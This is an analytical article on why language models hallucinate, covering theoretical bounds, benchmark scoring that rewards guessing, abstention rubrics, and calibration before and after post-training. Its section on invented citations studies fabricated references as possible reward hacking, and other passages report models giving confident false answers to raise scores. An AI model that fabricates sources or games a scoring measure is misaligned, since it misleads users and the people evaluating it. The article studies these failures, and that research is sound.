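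The assumption that facts are random and independent is more restrictive. It fits birthdays well, since knowing a thousand people's birthdays tells you nothing about the next person's. Most facts are less arbitrary. A surname is a clue to someone's birthplace, and a degree to their job. Kalai and Vempala accept that a model may hallucinate less about people who eat the same lunch every day, because it can learn the habit. Other facts follow from a rule. Even if no one has ever written down that 17 is less than 252,395, a model that has learned to compare numbers will get it right, and the theory gives no reason to expect errors on facts of this kind.

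The bound also depends on the number of possible answers. With 364 wrong dates, the term 2/|E| lowers the bound by about half a percentage point. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the term equals 2 and the bound no longer guarantees any errors. Someone who guesses on such questions will still be wrong half the time, but proving it requires the multiple-choice version of the theorem.

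Real documents also contain many connected facts, while the older proof allows only one per document. Kalai and Vempala concede that differences like this might lower the minimum rate of hallucination below their bound, but nobody has shown whether they do.

The assumption that base models are calibrated is reasonable, and measurements on multiple-choice tests support it. But those tests measure the probabilities of four options, while Kalai and Vempala's proof needs calibration over whole facts, however they are phrased. They admit that this is impractical to measure in a real model. The kind of calibration matters because trigram models are calibrated from token to token, yet they mostly produce gibberish instead of plausible falsehoods.

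Post-training can move a model so far from calibration that the bound may no longer constrain it. The theory therefore explains why a base model hallucinates but not why a finished assistant still does. The *Nature* article gives a separate explanation for the assistant, based on how developers score their tests.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define a hallucination as any mismatch between a model's answers and a function that gives the correct answers. They use results from learning theory to show that no computable model can learn every computable function, so any model used as a general problem solver must hallucinate somewhere.

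Proofs of this type use a diagonal argument. All possible models are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the questions are numbered in the same way. The correct answer to question 1 is then defined as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question.

The argument holds for any architecture and any amount of training, but it guarantees only one wrong answer, possibly to a contrived question that nobody ever asks. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this objection and argues that this kind of inevitability cannot explain the problems people have in practice. The definition of hallucination is also strict, because any mismatch with the correct answer counts, even "I don't know". The singleton bound is far more informative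 about why chatbots invent birthdays, because it identifies which facts are at risk and gives a rate.

Another line of work studies what a program can learn from valid examples alone. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan considered a program that sees strings from an unknown language without being told its mistakes. According to Das and Srivastava's (2026) summary in *Innovation*, the program can eventually produce new strings that are all valid, even though it may never identify the language.

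A model that avoids all errors may have to leave out valid output. Suppose that the valid strings are either all the even numbers or only the multiples of 8, and that the training examples are 8, 16 and 40. A program that outputs only multiples of 8 makes no errors either way, but if all even numbers are valid, it leaves out three quarters of them. If it outputs 2, it may be wrong. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved a general form of this trade-off in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output.

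Losing some range is often acceptable for an assistant. A user who asks for the capital of France needs one correct answer and doesn't mind if the model can't produce every other true sentence about France. The loss matters more when someone asks for a fact that a cautious model leaves out.

Das and Srivastava's own result does not assume calibration. In their terms, a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements that are not in its training data. If the training data are all true, a model that hallucinates must be innovating, since its false statements can't have come from the data. They also prove that, with high probability, a model that innovates hallucinates. Suppose that at most 1,000 of a million unseen statements are true, and that nothing in the training data favors one over another. Then any new statement has at most a 0.1% chance of being true. If the model spreads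 probability over many new statements, most of it falls on false ones, and if it concentrates the probability on one, that statement is almost certainly false. Either way, the rate of hallucination is close to the rate of innovation.

This apparent proof that a language model can't say anything both new and true depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption is roughly right for strangers' birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can produce new, correct sums indefinitely. The framework also treats a statement as true only if it can occur in the source of the training text, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated a truth that Wikipedia lacks.

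Das and Srivastava tested the link between innovation and hallucination on simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The two rose and fell together, whether people or language models judged the text. But the judges only decided whether a text could be a review, which is closer to a test for gibberish than for falsehood. Das and Srivastava also note that feedback on a model's output might reduce hallucination while preserving innovation.

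Anyone could build a system that answers questions and never states a falsehood, which is the simplest objection to claims that hallucination is inevitable. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues describes one that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and it can also produce sums that appear in no text. The system does not contradict the singleton bound, because it is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. People often answer a question about a birthday with a date, which this system almost never does. Kalai and Vempala had already warned that their theorem "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable".

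The objection is correct, although such a system is too limited to replace a chatbot. A language model would need broad knowledge and would also have to decline questions it can't answer. In the case with 100 million training examples, a model that had memorized every birthday in its text would need to decline the roughly 20% of questions about people who don't appear in that text. Its users would lose very little, because a guess at one of those birthdays has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

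## Why later training and testing keep models guessing

Post-training can teach an assistant to say "I don't know" instead of guessing Mia Holdner's birthday, but assistants still guess. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, and all three gave confident wrong answers, including "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models, most of which give no credit for admitting ignorance.

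### Right-or-wrong scoring

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability p of being correct, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing scores higher on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Over 365 such questions, a model that guesses scores about one point more than a model that abstains, but it also gives about 364 false birthdays.

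Test scores affect models indirectly, because developers use them to choose training data, training methods and the version to release. This gives an advantage to versions that guess more. Reinforcement learning can reward guessing directly, if the program that checks the answers gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential tests, drawn from four leaderboards, give essentially no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users on a 10-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a made-up answer may still score higher than "I don't know".

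This shows that the incentive exists, but the size of its effect is less clear, because Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under two scoring rules and compare the results.

### Penalties for errors

Some exams for people subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error costs L points. An answer with probability p of being correct then earns, on average,

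p − L × (1 − p)

This is above zero exactly when

p > L / (1 + L)

so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds L/(1+L).

| Penalty L | Answer only above | Average score for an answer with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 |

The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, which is a misprint. A penalty of 2 puts the threshold at 67%.

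Giving partial credit for abstaining leads to the same decisions. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and an error earns nothing, a model again scores best on average by answering only when its chance of being right is above 75%.

Even a tiny penalty is enough to discourage guessing at birthdays, since a guess with 1 chance in 365 of being right loses points on average once the penalty, L, exceeds 1/364. Discouraging a guess between two equally likely candidates requires an L above 1. No single penalty suits every use, because an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator.

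Penalties can reverse a ranking. SimpleQA is a test of 4,326 short factual questions, and Kalai and colleagues use it to compare two OpenAI models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with L = 0 | Score with L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |

On accuracy, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini by two percentage points. But if each wrong answer loses one point, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 and o4-mini scores −51, both below the 0 that a model would get by abstaining on every question. A penalty of about 0.04 points is enough to reverse the accuracy ranking, because o4-mini gave only two more correct answers per hundred questions and 49 more wrong ones.

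For the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison and added a version with an instruction in the question to make a best guess. With that instruction, GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, just above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the ordinary test had therefore come from abstaining more rather than from knowing less. It also seems to have abstained on questions it was likely to get wrong, since 43% of its answers were correct when it was free to abstain, compared with only about 9% of the answers it added when told to guess.

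### Telling the model the scoring rule

A model can't adapt to a scoring penalty that the test question doesn't mention. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, test questions that tell the model how wrong answers and abstentions will be scored. To see what difference this makes, they tested a simple way of reducing hallucination under both kinds of scoring. The model answers a question twice, independently, and judges whether the answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first one. Otherwise, it abstains.

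They ran this check on four frontier models with all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. In each cell below, the first number is the average score per question without the check and the second is the score with it:

| Model | Rule hidden, L = 0 | Rule hidden, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
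| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's score when the rule is hidden and wrong answers carry no penalty, as in ordinary accuracy scoring, but it helps in every other case. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, even though it reduces errors.

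The penalty seems to matter more here than whether the model is told about it. With L = 1, the check also helps when the rule is hidden, and it helps most of the models more than when the rule is stated. Stating the rule also improves the models' results without the check. Grok 4, for example, goes from 0.02 to 0.22.

The small gains with a stated rule and no penalty are weaker evidence about abstention. The instructions in that case forbid abstaining, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The slight improvement in accuracy may therefore come from the second attempt.

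All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero without the check, so it would have done better by never answering.

Smaller models may not follow the threshold at all. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions, using the rubric wording from the *Nature* article. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase also made the models abstain slightly less.

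Some decisions also contradicted each other. A model declined to answer at one threshold and then answered at a stricter one on 13.5% of the questions on average, and on 40% for the worst model. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct, so poor self-assessment isn't the whole explanation. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

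So a model can abstain often because of how the prompt is worded. Moon's results cover open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the frontier models in the *Nature* experiment did react to the threshold. But the abstention rate alone doesn't show whether a model is reacting to the threshold or to the wording.

Even if a model follows thresholds well, users rarely say how sure they want it to be, a practical limit that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. The scoring also has no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1912", which is often more useful than a flat statement or a refusal.

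### Invented citations before and after post-training

Comparing the same model before and after post-training shows more directly what post-training does. Naboulsi (2026) made this comparison for invented references in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training while doing worse at what the measure is supposed to capture. If the judges in preference training like answers with sources but don't look them up, a fake citation raises an answer's score as much as a real one.

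Naboulsi registered the predictions and the analysis before querying any model. The 900 questions cover US federal court cases, scientific papers and medical research. A third have well-known sources, a third have real but rarely cited sources, and a third concern things that don't exist, so any citation for these must be false. The main comparison used three families of open models, each at four stages: the base model, after training to imitate example answers, after preference training, and the final release.

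On the questions with rarely cited sources, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for final releases. Post-training doesn't change a model's size, so the limited capacity that Kalai and Vempala suggested as the cause of invented references can't explain this rise by itself.

However, the base models avoided false citations mostly by citing nothing, not by being more careful. Only 5% of the OLMo 2 base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76% of the final release's.

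The prompt also had a large effect. When Naboulsi asked for at least two citations, the share of answers with a fabricated one rose from 34% to 74% in the post-trained models. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised the share to 45%, so length explains only part of the increase. In the three original base models, asking for citations lowered fabrication from 9% to under 1%, largely because the models stopped citing. But one of three models Naboulsi added later, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated more when asked for citations.

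Post-training raised fabrication about as steeply on questions with well-known sources as on those with rarely cited ones, contrary to Naboulsi's registered prediction. Naboulsi expected a steeper rise for rarely cited sources because a model probably can't recall them and so is most likely to invent one. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size with the original 12 models. With 15 models the chance was 83%, and the estimate went slightly against the prediction.

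Most of the increase had happened by the end of the imitation stage. The odds of a fabricated citation were 10 times those of the base model after imitation and 17 times after preference training, and they did not rise further in the final release. Imitation is a form of text prediction, so much of the rise may come from predicting example answers that do what the user asked.

This leaves two explanations. One is that training rewarded answers for looking well sourced. Naboulsi supports this with a simple judge that uses only surface features of citations. It picked the final release over the base model 86% of the time, and the preference nearly vanished when both answers had the same number of citations. A reward that counts sources would favor the models that fabricate more, but the experiment doesn't show that the developers used such a reward.

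The other explanation is instruction-following. A model that has learned to do what users ask, but can't look anything up, will invent sources when asked for them, whether or not anyone rewarded fake ones. Naboulsi concedes that the study can't separate the two explanations, because that would require changing the reward during training.

The exact percentages are also uncertain because a language model with web search decided which doubtful citations were fabricated. Judged against one person's labels, about a fifth of its fabrication verdicts were wrong. But the differences between base and post-trained models are far too large for errors of this size to explain easily.

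### Can incentives replace grounding?

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive explanation altogether. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, represents relations between tokens and has no access to the world those tokens describe. It always has to produce a next token, and a low probability means that similar text is rare, not that the model has recognized a missing fact. On this view, "I don't know" is another pattern of words that the model produces when the context resembles those in which people wrote it, so rewards can make the pattern more common, but the model can't learn from them when it is appropriate.

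Their evidence comes from a system they call a Licensing Oracle, which checks a model's proposed answer against a structured database and makes the model abstain if the answer doesn't pass. In tests on US rivers and on philosophers, no false answer got through.

This result is close to guaranteed, because if a database holds the correct answers and blocks everything that disagrees with it, it will stop false answers from any model. The tests show that an outside check is enough in two small, well-organized subjects, but not that it is the only method that works. Many questions that people ask a chatbot also have no such database to check against.

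The SimpleQA results are also hard to reconcile with the claim that a model has no basis for choosing when to abstain. GPT-5-mini was right far more often on the questions it chose to answer than on those it answered only when told to guess. Something in its computations separated the two groups, even if it only tracked how obscure the topic was.

Kalai and colleagues take nearly the opposite position. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, said in a talk that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero, because a model can always decline to answer. He calls the goal "behavioral calibration", meaning that the model answers only when its confidence exceeds a given threshold.

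The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Kalai and colleagues also trace the original errors to text prediction, and they agree that no scoring rule can supply a birthday that the training text lacks. A scoring rule can, however, change what the model does without the birthday. How well this works depends on how well the model can estimate its own accuracy, and Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that we can't assume it does this well. Moon's small models could abstain and were given a stated reason to, but they still did not follow the rule.

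### Error rates of current models

Since November 2025, a widely followed test has subtracted points for errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, a penalty of L = 1. When the test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to be wrong than right. In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score, 67, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version without the questions that had become too easy. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the remaining 9%.

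The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. For Fable 5.2 that is 12 out of 21, or about 57%, although only 12% of all its answers are wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4%, which means they almost never give a wrong answer when they don't have the full one. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) therefore reported Carbon as the frontier model least likely to hallucinate.

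However, a model doesn't need much knowledge to get a low rate, since one that declines every question has a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. On an earlier version of the test, a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest rate Artificial Analysis measured, 1%.

Leaderboards have begun to include these measures. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test now makes up 10% of the company's overall index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. This discourages wrong answers, but because the rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly, a model can lose points by learning more. If a model with 79% right, 12% wrong and 9% unanswered learns enough to answer another 1% correctly instead of leaving them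 unanswered, its accuracy rises to 80%, but its hallucination rate also rises, from 12/21 to 12/20. Their combined contribution to the index falls slightly, from 10.04 to 10.00. The main score, right minus wrong, rises whenever a right answer replaces an unanswered question.

Several models released in 2026 guess more than their predecessors. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions. Its accuracy was 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, and its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As a share of all questions, right and wrong answers both increased by about 1.8 points, so the net score did not change. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 answers more often when it is uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50%, though its net score improved. Anthropic describes a similar change in Mythos 5.1, which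 gave more right and more wrong answers than Mythos 5 and had a slightly lower net score.

Under a penalty of one point, some of this guessing is correct, because answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. For a user who needs 75% certainty, the appropriate penalty is 3 points. Fable 5.1 would then score about −4, less than a model that never answers, and Fable 5.2 would score about 43 on the newer set of questions. The test questions didn't state such a penalty, and either model might have abstained more if they had.

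## Probability, stated confidence and tone

A model that answers only when it is at least 75% sure needs some measure of how sure it is. "Confidence" can refer to three such measures, which can differ widely for the same wrong answer.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a toy example. The right answer to a multiple-choice question is A, but the model picks C, with a computed probability of 0.46. It then writes an explanation, and the tone persuades a reader that C is 95% likely to be right. Tone here means everything in the text that makes it sound more or less certain, including hedges such as "probably", the amount of detail and the length. Suppose the reader also asks the model how sure it is, and it writes "80%". That figure is its stated confidence, which differs from both the computed probability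 and the reader's estimate.

A model can be well calibrated in one of these senses and badly in another. Users normally see only the text, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, so they can't take the 0.46 as a warning.

Even the computed probability is harder to measure than the example suggests. In a multiple-choice test, the answer is a single letter, and the model gives each letter a probability. In free text, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing, so the probability of that answer is split among them. Some researchers average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Others ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability it gives to "true", or ask the question many times and count how often the answers agree. These methods can give different results for the same model.

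### Probabilities in base models

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave the best-known early evidence that base models are well calibrated. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but preference training made it less well calibrated. Few developers have published such figures since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

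Calibration is easier on multiple-choice questions, because the whole answer is one token and the training loss acts on it directly. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether base models are also calibrated on the meaning of a free answer. They put each question to a model 50 times at a temperature of 1 and grouped the answers by meaning. If 40 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 0.8. They ran more than 650 such tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of math problems.

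Nearly all the base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated, and size made no clear difference. Small base models are wrong more often than large ones, but their answers also vary more.

This is surprising because nothing in the training groups answers by meaning. The explanation extends the argument that an overconfident model can reduce its loss by lowering its probabilities. To make its most common answer, such as "Paris", less likely, the model has to shift probability at the first token away from every opening that leads to "Paris". It can only do so if it can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. It does not need the right answer for this. When asked for Mia Holdner's birthday, for example, a model only has to predict that its answers will scatter over the year.

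Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in their sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume that training finds every adjustment that is easy to learn. As a check, they trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a base model's answers to grade-school math problems. The models for which this worked well were also better calibrated. The check covers one family of models and one set of problems, but it supports the explanation in a way that good calibration alone would not.

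The explanation also predicts when calibration should fail:

- **Worked solutions.** A model that reasons in writing usually can't predict its final answer from the question. Base models that wrote out solutions were indeed badly calibrated on math. On the grade-school problems they were underconfident, because the most common answer was nearly always right but far from all of the 50 attempts reached it.
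- **Preference training and reinforcement learning.** These do not minimize the prediction loss, so there is no reason to expect calibration. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident.
- **Popular misconceptions.** The argument requires test questions that resemble the training text, with right answers as common as they are there. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold for TruthfulQA, the test of copied falsehoods.

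### Large calibration errors in mathematics

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, March 2026) seems to contradict these results. It reports expected calibration errors above 0.3 for every "base" model in the study, on problems from two American math competitions.

The choice of models and the way they answered explain most of the contradiction. The paper uses "base" to mean a model before the reinforcement learning that Ma and colleagues added. The "base" models listed in its tables include Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both of which had already been post-trained. The models also wrote out their solutions, which is enough to disrupt calibration even in a true base model.

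Calibration also depends on how difficult the problems are. On a set of problems where Qwen3-8B got 85% right, its calibration error was 0.075. On the 2025 AIME, a much harder competition, it got 20% right and the error was 0.486. Its confidence fell much less than its accuracy.

The way Ma and colleagues measure confidence may add to the error. They define it as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens, but a solution of 300 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each would then have a confidence of only 0.05. They report average confidences of 0.88 and more, which must come from something closer to an average per token. That kind of average can be high even when the answer is likely to be wrong, because a model can give a high probability to each token of a mistaken solution. The measure can't explain all of the error, though, because Qwen3-8B's stated confidence was even less accurate,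 with an average error of 0.435 over five tests, compared with 0.311 for its probabilities.

### Stated confidence and tone in the training text

When a model is asked for a percentage, it predicts the answer token by token, like any other text, based on what it learned in training about which percentages people write in such places. The stated percentage is therefore not a readout of the model's computed probability.

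Models trained only to predict text are bad at stating their confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six base models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The calibration error averaged 0.06 when it was calculated from the probabilities of the answer letters, but 0.39 when the models were shown each of the four options in turn and asked for the percentage chance that it was right. Only one option in four is right, so a model that gave 64% for every option would have the same 0.39 error.

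One likely reason is that a writer's stated confidence reflects what the writer knows. Someone who writes "I'm 95% sure" about a sister's birthday probably has good grounds. A model that has never seen the birthday can still produce the phrase, and the training loss penalizes this only if people don't write such phrases in that context.

The same reasoning applies to tone. An encyclopedia gives a date of birth without saying how sure its editors are. People also seldom write about what they don't know. If a thousand people see a question about Mia Holdner's birthday on a forum, the one who knows may reply, and the other 999 move on without posting "I don't know". Text therefore contains much less doubt than its readers have, and a model that fits the text will sound like someone who has looked the answer up.

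Some kinds of writing hedge a great deal, especially scientific articles. A model that imitates them learns to hedge where scientists do, on questions that nobody has settled. It may say that the causes of a disease "remain unclear" and then give an invented reference in a factual tone.

This account of tone is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2024 hypothesis that models overstate their confidence because they imitate how people express it. The poor percentages from base models fit this account, but they also fit the simpler explanation that these models are bad at using percentages. A direct test would vary the share of hedged sentences in the training text while keeping the facts the same, much as Miao and Kearns varied the share of singletons.

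A model's stated confidence can be inaccurate even when the model has computed a better estimate. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity predicts how often it will answer a question correctly. The pattern of activity that carries this information is almost unrelated to the pattern that determines the model's stated confidence.

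### Confident errors after post-training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, made the largest of these comparisons between base models and their post-trained versions. They asked five pairs of open models 22,267 short factual questions, always took the most likely next token, and computed the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities. An answer counts as confident if this mean is at least 0.95. Each cell below gives the base model first and the post-trained version second. The share of confident answers that were wrong is calculated from the paper's counts.

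| Model | Accuracy | Confident errors | Confident answers that were wrong | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
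| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

Confident errors were 10 to 35 times as common in the post-trained models as in the base models, partly because the post-trained models gave two to four times as many confident answers overall. The share of confident answers that were wrong is therefore a fairer measure. If the probabilities were calibrated, this share would be at most 5%. It is within that limit for all five base models and far above it for all five post-trained models.

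Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 percentage points. This drop can't explain the confident errors, since the total number of wrong answers rose by less than a quarter. But it may account for roughly a fifth to two fifths of the increase in the last column, because a model's calibration error rises by roughly 0.10 if its accuracy drops by 10 points while its confidence stays the same.

The drop in accuracy is also suspicious. The base models saw two sample questions with short answers before each real question, while the post-trained models got only an instruction. In an appendix to the same paper, accuracy on the same questions rises by 9 to 15 points after post-training. Confident errors increase in both sets of results, but for Qwen3-8B they increase by a factor of 35 in one and 10 in the other, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

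Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the base model and the post-trained model the same prompt. On MMLU, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but worsened calibration, increasing the calibration error from 0.06 to 0.19.

Does the damage lie in the model's parameters or in the chat format, the markers that divide a conversation into turns? In the tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, adding the chat format raised the error only a little further, to 0.22. Huang and colleagues also removed the format and counted confident errors again:

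| Model | Base model | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, no chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They conclude that the parameters account for most of the increase, because 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as in the base model remain after the chat format is removed. But removing the format eliminated between 47% and 83% of the confident errors, which suggests that it plays a larger role than they conclude. The comparison is also uneven, because the prompt without the chat format lacked the sample questions that the base models saw. Together, the two studies show that the changed parameters do harm in any format, and that the chat format adds to it by an amount that depends on the test.

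Huang and colleagues tried five ways of changing how Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers without retraining it, and none removed more than 8.3% of its confident errors. Telling the model to say "I do not know" when in doubt removed 5.6%, but it then kept only 65% of its correct answers. Asking it to review its answer removed 4.9% and kept 81% of the correct answers. Taking the most common of ten answers removed 6.8%, and could hardly have removed more, because the model repeats about two thirds of its confident errors when it answers again.

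The "I don't know" instruction that Kim and colleagues tried worked much better, but they counted all wrong answers, while Huang and colleagues counted only those to which the model gave a very high probability. Such an instruction may work mainly on answers that were already uncertain.

### Why post-training raises confidence

Huang and colleagues tested a series of Llama-3.1-8B models with published training stages and found that the share of confident answers that were wrong rose after each stage. It was 4% for the base model, 8% after training to imitate example answers, 12% after preference training and 13% after reinforcement learning.

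Imitation training uses the same loss as text prediction, so it should keep a model calibrated on text like the examples. Nakkiran and colleagues found that an imitation-trained version of Mistral-7B was much better calibrated than one that also had preference training. But whoever wrote the example answers may have known facts that the model doesn't. Training on such answers teaches the model to state that kind of fact firmly, whether or not it has learned it.

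The loss used in preference training may be part of the cause. In a common method, the loss for a pair of answers always falls as training widens the gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one. It is 0.31 when the gap has widened by 1, 0.05 when it has widened by 3 and 0.007 when it has widened by 5. Huang and colleagues argue that this pushes probabilities toward certainty even when the model has no knowledge of the facts. The prediction loss, by contrast, is lowest when the probability matches the frequency in the text. This argument about preference training holds only if every judge prefers the same answer. If 80% of judges preferred one answer and 20% the other, the loss would be lowest when the gap had widened by about 1.4. But most preference data contain only one judgment per pair, so little besides the end of training stops the gap from growing.

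The judges may also favor confident answers regardless of their quality. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models, which stand in for human judges during preference training. They attached a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of an answer and 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently rated the copy with the high confidence score above the other, even when the answer was bad. When the better of two different answers carried the low confidence score, the reward models rated the worse answer higher far more often than they did without the scores.

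This is good evidence of a bias in the reward models, though a number at the end of an answer is not the same as a confident tone. The effect on the finished models is less clear. Preference-trained models gave scores near the top of the scale more often than their predecessors did. Yet for the Llama model that Leng and colleagues trained, the calibration error of stated confidence fell in nine of twelve comparisons. On grade-school math with written reasoning, the error fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. These figures imply that average stated confidence was close to 100% both before and after training, so the error fell because the model became more accurate.

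Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards has a similar effect on probabilities, for a reason that takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose that on some kind of question answer A is right 60% of the time and B 40%, and the model can't tell the cases apart. If it answers A with probability q, its average reward is

0.6 × q + 0.4 × (1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2 × q

which is highest when q is 1. The prediction loss would have settled at 0.6. Always answering A is the better policy for a user who wants one answer, but the probability no longer shows that A is wrong 40% of the time. Scoring that rewards guesses discourages abstention in much the same way.

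Ma and colleagues observed this when they trained Qwen3-8B on math problems with such rewards. Its average confidence on one competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Over five tests, its accuracy rose from 49% to 60%, and the overall calibration error of its probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248, again because accuracy had moved closer to confidence. But the error counted only over groups of answers in which confidence exceeded accuracy grew from 0.312 to 0.362. Its stated confidence also became less informative. The probability that a right answer got a higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 61% to 53%, close to the 50% that random scores would give.

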